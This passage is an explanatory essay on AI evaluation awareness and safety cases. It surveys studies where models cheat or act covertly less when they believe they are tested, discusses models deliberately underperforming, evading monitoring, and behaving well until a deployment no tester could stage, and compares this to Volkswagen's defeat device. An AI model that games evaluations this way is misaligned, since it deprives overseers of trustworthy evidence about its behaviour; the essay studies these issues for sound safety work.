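Apollo and OpenAI edited a model's reasoning to see whether thinking about being in a test changed its behaviour. The model acted covertly more often when they removed passages about being in a test, and less often when they inserted such passages. Hobbhahn calls the effect statistically clear, but it did not account for all of the covert behaviour.

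Other models have reacted differently. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) adjusted the parameters of three open models to make them reason more or less about being tested. One model, Qwen3, carried out harmful tasks in realistic settings twice as often when it was made less aware of tests. In some cases more awareness also increased compliance, perhaps because the model treated the request as fictional and therefore harmless.

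A model's behavior seems to depend more on what it thinks a test is for than on whether it suspects one. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often in replies where it reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than in replies where it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found that telling an agent it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to the results, but telling it what the evaluation measured made a large difference. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. They also found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable decisions in real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most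 often guessed the wrong purpose for the test. So a test can make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is.

Some studies have found that whether models think they are observed has almost no effect on how readily they comply. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one in which only five of 25 models had a difference in compliance, or "compliance gap", of more than 1 percent.

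That may be changing. The pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable in a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one sentence, which said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, changed the rate of cheating as follows:

| Model | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
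| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

If a developer had run only the version with the sentence, it would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating in the other version by a factor of nearly five. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The trend is still worrying, because the newer model looks better in both versions but is much harder to measure.

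Anthropic reported that 43 percent of the transcripts in an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 contained internal signs that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 36 percent or less for three other recent models. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how large this effect was or whether it made the model look better or worse. Without such an estimate, readers cannot correct the audit's results for test awareness.

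Evaluators have sometimes declined to report results they did not trust. In October 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of its blackmail-type tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because it doubted that they represented real extreme situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model too often talked about being in a test.

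### Why a measure of awareness is hard to validate

Suppose a developer has a detector that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether the model believes it is being tested. To measure the detector's accuracy, the developer needs cases where they already know what the model believed. The source of a prompt doesn't establish this, because the model may mistake a real user's exam question for a test, or a test question for a real request. Asking the model afterwards may create a suspicion it didn't have before, and a model with something to hide could lie.

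Donnelly and colleagues tried to address this problem by training Qwen3.5-27B to print a section sign (§) in its reply whenever it recognised a test, without discussing testing in its reasoning. They then tried detectors built on the original model, but none reliably predicted when the sign would appear.

This is a useful negative result, but the trained model mostly reacted to exam-style questions. With no special instructions, it printed the sign on 91 percent of questions from a general-knowledge exam and on none of Anthropic's blackmail-type scenarios. The original model had voiced suspicion about the user's intent in 13.5 percent of those scenarios. A detector that predicted the sign perfectly might therefore still miss the kind of recognition that matters most here.

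A model can behave differently in tests even when its reasoning does not mention them. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained two models to write code in a slightly different style when a prompt looked like a test. They then resampled the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of tests. The difference in style between test-like and ordinary prompts was still 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in the other.

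Even a detector that worked on every test and every ordinary conversation would not show whether the model would treat a dangerous deployment as it treats the tests. Checking that requires observing the model in a dangerous deployment. A mock deployment cannot replace one because it also has to be safe, so a model that classified both the mock deployment and the test as tests would be right. Records from an older model help only if people will use the new model in the same way.

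Hsu and Arnesen could measure the difference between tests and real use because real use included many decisions like those in the tests, but nobody has a similar set of real opportunities to cause a catastrophe.

### Testing the tests with people

One proposal avoids putting the untrusted model in danger's way by sending in people instead. It would work roughly like this:

1. The developer builds mock tests, modelled on the real ones, and mock deployments. The mock deployments are dangerous in the way real ones are, with working tools and access to real systems.
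2. Trusted experts, helped by AI tools that are safe to use, explore each environment and try to work out which kind it is.
3. The developer trains a language model on transcripts of their sessions, labelled with the right answers, to make the same judgement. This is meant to catch patterns in the text that people overlook. Training on the right answers also makes it harder for the model to feign ignorance.
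4. If neither the experts nor the trained model can tell the environments apart, a new model of about expert ability probably can't either.

The first main assumption is that the experts and their classifier are at least as good at this as the model would be. The biggest doubt is about exploration, because a language model can infer a surprising amount from a little text and might use that to decide what to investigate next. The classifier sees only what the experts chose to look at, so it could miss evidence that the model would have looked for. Nobody seems to know whether models are good at choosing what to investigate in this way. The assumption fails for models far beyond human experts, but the proposal is not meant for them.

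The other assumption is that the mock pair is at least as easy to tell apart as the real pair. Anything that makes the mock pair easier for the experts to tell apart only makes the resulting bound more cautious. The assumption could fail if real tests differ from real deployments in a way that the mock versions don't reproduce.

The method takes a lot of resources, so a developer would probably start with less demanding versions, such as training a classifier to distinguish the test from deployment using the opening prompts alone. If that classifier succeeds, the test is unrealistic and needs more work. If it fails, the developer has learned little, because a model in deployment can do much more than read the opening prompt.

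### One recognisable case in a billion

The most serious objection to this proposal is that a model could behave well whenever it was unsure whether it was being tested, and do harm only in a situation that no tester could have staged. It would not have to recognise deployments in general to do this.

Average accuracy hides this possibility. Suppose a model, given one test and one deployment, recognises the deployment with certainty in a share *f* of pairs and guesses in the rest. Its accuracy is then

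$$f + \frac{1-f}{2} = \frac{1+f}{2}$$

The best accuracy that Souly and colleagues found on ordinary tasks, 62 percent, could therefore mean slightly better than chance guessing on every pair, or certainty about 24 percent of the pairs and guessing on the rest. The table shows how little the accuracy would change if only a small share of the pairs were identified with certainty.

| Share of deployments recognised with certainty | Accuracy | Recognised among a billion deployments |
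|---|---|---|
| 24% | 62% | 240 million |
| 1% | 50.5% | 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50.005% | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 50.00005% | 1,000 |

Distinguishing 50.005 percent accuracy from guessing would take about 400 million comparisons. Asking the experts to say when they are certain would take far fewer, but they would still need to see about 30,000 mock deployments to have a 95 percent chance of meeting one they could recognise with certainty. If they were never certain in 1,000 mock deployments, the upper bound on the share they could recognise would be 0.3 percent, or 3 million in a billion.

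The ratio *R* from the section on rare failures is infinite for a case that no test could contain, so test results put no limit on how the model might behave in that case.

The objection does assume a lot about the model. For it to hold, the recognisable case must also offer a way to do serious harm, and the model must have passed up every doubtful opportunity until then. Training may well produce cruder habits, which would probably show up earlier. This is a reason to expect some warning from current models, though it gets weaker as models become more consistent and better at planning.

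### Drug trials and Volkswagen's engines

People can react to being in a drug trial, so medicine has long hidden from them who is getting the real drug, as in the heart-rhythm trial. This works because a placebo can look exactly like the drug. It is much harder to make a convincing but harmless imitation of a chance to seize control, especially if the model being tested can investigate before it acts.

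Software can behave differently during a test without being intelligent. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen had programmed some of its engines to activate their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. The cars met the American limits in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road, according to the Wikipedia article that Cold Takes quotes. Repeating the laboratory test would have produced the same false result.

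Cold Takes guesses that regulators caught Volkswagen because they could measure emissions on the road and understand how the software worked. Measuring a car's exhaust on an ordinary road tests it in real deployment and endangers nobody. A developer cannot safely test an AI model by giving it a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe. Judging by the detectors that Donnelly and colleagues tried, developers also cannot yet read a model's internal workings well enough to find a rule for behaving differently during tests. A model could pick up such a rule in training without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers wrote theirs on purpose.

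## Combining the evidence in a safety case

No single kind of evidence is enough to show that a system is safe in a hazard that can't be tested directly, so developers combine several kinds in a safety case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company wants to run driverless cars in one city at up to 25 mph. It claims that the cars will cause fewer than 0.02 serious injuries per million miles (one per 50 million miles) to children who run into the road. To support this, it multiplies estimates of how often children run out in front of the cars (exposure), how likely a car is to hit a child who does (conditional failure probability), and how likely a collision is to cause serious injury (severity).

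| Factor | Evidence | Best estimate | Upper bound | Linking assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Cameras on human-driven cars recorded 40 children running out in 20 million miles | 2 per million miles | 2.8 per million miles | The driverless cars will meet running children as often as those drivers did |
| Conditional failure probability | The car hit the child in 10 of 1,000 simulated scenes based on the recordings | 1% | 1.9% | The software responds to a simulated child as it would to a real one |
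| Severity | An injury model converts the impact speeds in those 10 collisions into injuries | 0.2 serious injuries per collision | 0.3 | A model fitted to past crashes holds for children hit by this car |

The best estimates multiply to 0.004 serious injuries per million miles, or one per 250 million miles. Each upper bound has 98.3 percent confidence instead of the usual 95, so the chance that any of the three is too low is at most 5 percent. The upper bounds multiply to 0.016 per million miles, or one per 63 million, which is still within the claim.

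These bounds account for sampling error but not for a false linking assumption. If real children are harder to detect than simulated ones, the true conditional failure probability might be 5 percent, and running another 10,000 simulations would not reveal the error. At that probability, and with the other two factors at their upper bounds, the cars would injure 0.042 children per million miles, twice the limit.

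The company therefore has to support each link separately. For exposure, it can check that its cars will use the same streets at the same hours as the recorded drivers. For conditional failure probability, it can repeat some of the scenes on a track, with a dummy whose sensor data it has checked against data from real children. For severity, it can compare the injury model's predictions with records of children hit by similar cars. It must also use the impact speeds from the scenes in which its car failed, because a car that fails mainly at higher speeds will cause worse injuries than an estimate based on all the scenes would predict.

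### Arguments that can fail separately

The company could add a different argument based on its operating record. If its cars drove 150 million miles without seriously injuring a running child, the rule of three would give an upper bound of one such injury per 50 million miles, without multiplying anything. This argument has its own weaknesses, such as missing accident reports or a recent software update, but it does not depend on how realistic the simulated child is.

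Suppose that each argument has a 10 percent chance of being unsound. If they fail independently, the chance that both are unsound is 1 percent. If they share an assumption, it can be as high as 10 percent. Let *s* be the chance that the shared assumption is false, and *x* the chance that an argument fails for a reason of its own when the shared assumption is true. The chance that both are unsound is then

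$$s + (1-s)\,x^2$$

| Chance that the shared assumption is false | Chance that both arguments are unsound |
|---|---|
| 0 (nothing shared) | 1.0% |
| 2% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% (all doubt shared) | 10% |

A third argument with the same 5 percent weakness would reduce the doubt only from 5.3 to 5.0 percent. A track test and a simulation are a poor pair, for example, if the engineers built the simulated child from scans of the dummy. (The claim may still be true when every argument for it is unsound, but nobody would have good grounds for believing it.)

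In *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems* (2007), Bev Littlewood and David Wright built a probability model of a safety case that combined statistical testing with a verification argument about the software. In one fairly plausible example, adding the verification argument cut the doubt to a third of what it had been. But they found that a second argument can lower confidence even when its evidence is entirely favourable.

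An invented example shows how that can happen. Before any testing, a company is 80 percent sure that its car is safe and 90 percent sure that its dummy is realistic. If the dummy is too easy to detect, any car will pass every test. With a realistic dummy, a safe car always passes the standard test and an unsafe one passes 5 percent of the time. After a pass, the company should be 96.5 percent sure that the car is safe. It then runs a test so hard that, with a realistic dummy, a safe car would get a perfect score only one time in ten and an unsafe car never would. The car gets a perfect score. Because that score is so unlikely with a realistic dummy, the company should now strongly suspect that the dummy is too easy to detect, and its confidence in the car should fall to 88 percent.

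### When to stop testing

The company in the worked example ran 1,000 scenes, but it could equally have stopped at 500 or 5,000. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) criticises current practice for having no good rule for when to stop testing. Developers often aim for coverage, for instance by dividing speed, weather and other conditions into bands and testing each combination. The boundaries between bands are partly arbitrary. And a car that has passed a test in every combination still has an unknown probability of crashing, because coverage only measures which conditions the developer has tried.

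Their remedy is to estimate the probability of failure per scenario, weighting each kind of scenario by how often it arises in real driving. The assessor decides how much risk is tolerable, which determines when testing can stop. If the limit were one failure in 10,000 scenarios, a tester who drew scenarios at their real frequencies could stop after 30,000 scenarios without a failure.

Coverage may still be the better way to find faults. Suppose a tester can run 10,000 tests across 100 kinds of scene. If the only fault is in a kind that makes up one in 10,000 scenes, sampling scenes at their real frequencies would test that kind about once, while dividing the tests evenly would test it 100 times. If the fault is in a kind that makes up a fifth of scenes, sampling at real frequencies would test it about 2,000 times, while dividing the tests evenly would still test it 100 times. Zhao and colleagues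 conclude that neither approach is always better at making a car safer.

They also propose a check on the simulator, which they illustrate with invented data on near misses:

1. A car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road, or 3.4 percent.
2. The simulator produces 45 in 2,000 comparable scenarios, or 2.25 percent.
3. The tester wants 95 percent confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points. The data give only 83 percent, so the simulator fails.
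4. Doubling the number of simulations raises the confidence to 91 percent, which is still too low.
5. The engineers improve the simulator. It now produces near misses in 2.9 percent of scenarios and just passes.
6. The tester runs 50,000 scenarios on the improved simulator and gets a 95 percent interval of 2.7 to 3.0 percent.

The last interval describes the simulator and doesn't contain the 3.4 percent measured on the road. Allowing for the two-point difference that the tester agreed to tolerate widens it to roughly 0.7 to 5.0 percent. The 500 road scenarios alone gave about 1.8 to 5.0 percent, so the 50,000 simulations have not narrowed the range.

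The check is even weaker for rare failures. A few hundred road scenarios will usually contain no such failures, so a simulator that wrongly produces none will still match them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that trust in a simulator also has to come from the quality of its physical models and its development. They hope to develop a Bayesian version that combines this prior evidence with test results, much as conservative Bayesian inference does for road mileage.

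### What developers and regulators accept

Waymo decides for itself whether a new version of its software is ready, subject to state permits. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reported in May that the United States had no federal safety rule in force for automated driving systems. Waymo's *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025) treats the decision as a judgement about the risk remaining in a candidate release and sets out several criteria for it. Its comparison with a modelled attentive driver does not produce a crash rate, so passing it cannot by itself support a claim such as "less than once per 50 million miles".

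The new United Nations rules set a similar standard. A manufacturer must use simulation, track tests and road tests to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It must also have an audited safety management system, show that its virtual tests are credible, and monitor its vehicles after release, according to UN News. The rules do not set a fixed pass mark. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records that in May the UK proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it applies the careful-driver standard. One manufacturer might compare its system with a modelled driver, as Waymo does, and another might list the behaviours expected of a careful driver.

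This flexibility avoids tying the rules to tests that may soon be outdated, but it leaves the approval authority to judge the linking assumptions. Two authorities could reasonably disagree about whether the same simulator is good enough.

The rules come in two forms. One is a regulation that will bind the countries that apply it, including Japan and the members of the European Union, but it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object. The other is a template that countries such as the United States, China and Canada can write into their own law. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that China's representative described a national regulation based on the draft template but with more detailed provisions. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving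 Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules as the start of an evolving framework and not as definitive validation of the technology.

Frontier AI developers accept much less precise conclusions. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report: Claude Opus 4.6* concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the model's own actions contributing to a catastrophe. It relied partly on tests for hidden harmful goals and partly on safeguards, such as monitoring, that sustained sabotage would have to evade. A model much better at concealment than Anthropic thought would undermine both kinds of evidence. The conclusion applies only to Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has since released more capable models.

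### The dispute over safety cases for frontier AI

Buhl and colleagues proposed safety cases for frontier AI in 2024, partly because developers know more about their models than regulators do, and detailed rules would soon be out of date. A developer that has to argue for safety can choose the methods that suit its model, but must state assumptions it might otherwise leave implicit. Buhl and colleagues also sketched a safety case which argues that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe. It includes a margin for improvements, such as a year's expected progress in prompts and supporting software, and the developer has to write a new safety case once the model improves beyond that margin.

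They acknowledge that a poor safety case might pass review and that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) admit the same in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, although they are safety engineers who favour the method. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and other industries followed after accidents of their own. But the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 showed how a safety case can become paperwork that does little for safety.

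Habli also co-wrote a sharper critique, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the practice. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and revise it until the system is retired. In frontier AI, developers usually argue that they tested a finished model and found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

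Under one proposal, developers would identify each hazard early and record what they did about it at every stage. For weapons knowledge, a developer might record that the model learned it from training data and that the developer cannot remove all of it. The developer would then train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add more safety training for the requests that still succeed, and name the person who accepts the remaining risk.

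One reply is that the original proposal already allowed for this. Buhl and colleagues say that some safety cases begin before development and that developers update them throughout a system's life. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the 2024 paper briefly discusses such steps. The disagreement is mostly about emphasis, and the engineers are probably right that the AI literature has neglected development.

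A good record of development does not supply the missing evidence about behaviour. An aircraft engineer can often calculate how a design change will affect the strength of a wing. AI developers cannot yet calculate how a change in training will affect what a model does when it gets a dangerous opportunity, so they have to test it. As an example of risk reduction, Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a training method reduced scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. But those percentages come from tests, so the record of development is also subject to the safe-to-dangerous shift.

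Feakins and colleagues report that Greenblatt, who works on AI alignment, thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence rather than on arguing. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. That answers the complaint in principle, but someone whose job is to argue for release still has a reason to look harder for favourable evidence than for unfavourable evidence. Independent review helps only if the reviewers can see the unfavourable evidence too.

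The most direct objection is to the argument that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can show that a model has an ability but never that it lacks one. A model that fails may succeed with better prompts, more training or better tools. In one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of the instances of a common kind of software flaw. With better supporting software from other researchers, the same model exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

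Barnett and Thiergart offer one of several replies. To assess misuse, evaluators only have to draw out more of the model's dangerous capabilities than attackers could. They might manage this if they alone have a version without safety training, or can train it further on dangerous tasks. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle, but that current evaluations fall short and that the advantage disappears if somebody steals the model.

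Another reply is that upper bounds are always conditional, like the one from the novice trial in biology. A developer can make a similar conditional claim about a model and add a margin for better tools, but the GPT-4 Turbo example shows that the margin may have to be very large. The margin also cannot cover a model that deliberately underperforms on the test. Training the model on the task may bring out a hidden ability when people can supply good examples, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can supply examples of a kind of attack that nobody has discovered.

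A developer can also argue that monitoring and restricted access would prevent a capable model from doing harm, instead of arguing that the model is incapable of it. This argument works better for models that are clearly capable of harm, but the two arguments are less independent than they seem. If evaluators have underestimated the model's abilities, they have probably also underestimated its ability to evade the monitoring.

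On balance, Barnett and Thiergart are right that failing to find an ability does not show that it is absent, but the failure can still be useful evidence when skilled evaluators have tried hard and the model had no reason to hide anything. It is much weaker evidence that the risk is below a limit like one catastrophe in ten million years. A written safety case makes the gap between the evidence and such a claim easier to see, provided the developer plainly states the assumptions that connect them.

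### Acting while doubt remains

A decision-maker can approve a system for only some uses. The driverless-car company, for example, could keep its cars off streets near schools at the start and end of the school day. If half the recorded children ran out on those streets at those times, this would halve the exposure. Even if the true failure probability were 5 percent and the other factors were at their upper bounds, the rate would fall from 0.042 to 0.021 serious injuries per million miles, almost down to the limit. The European Medicines Agency made a similar choice when it withdrew its support for tecovirimat against mpox but kept the drug available for smallpox.

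The company could also release the cars in stages and stop for a review after 10 million miles. At the upper-bound rate of 0.016 per million miles, it should expect 0.16 serious injuries by then. If the true rate were 0.3, or 15 times the limit, an average of three children would be seriously injured, and there would be a 95 percent chance of at least one injury. The first stage would therefore reveal a gross error but not a modest one, and the company would learn of the gross error through injuries to children. Staged release is harder to justify when one failure could be a catastrophe.

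Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out dangerous abilities. OpenAI went further and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

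OpenAI could make this decision without knowing how often GPT-6.1 Astra would deceive real users. Bad behaviour in the tests was already a reason not to release the model, although good behaviour would not have shown whether it would behave as well when the stakes were real. Hsu and Arnesen found that safety tests can make a model look worse than it is. But a developer that wrongly shelves a model mainly loses time and revenue, while wrongly releasing one can harm a great many people.

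OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company's stricter requirements are slowing releases. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. When a developer rejects one model and then tests another, passing becomes somewhat weaker evidence. If an unsafe model has a 10 percent chance of passing, a developer that tests five unsafe models in turn has a 41 percent chance of approving at least one. Outsiders can allow for this only if developers publish how many candidates failed.

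A shelved model can still cause harm, because the developer keeps it. Barnett and Thiergart warn that training a powerful misaligned model and using it inside the company could lead to a loss of control. Refusing to release such a model protects the public from misuse, but to remove its opportunities to cause harm, the developer's staff would also have to stop using it or restrict what it can access.
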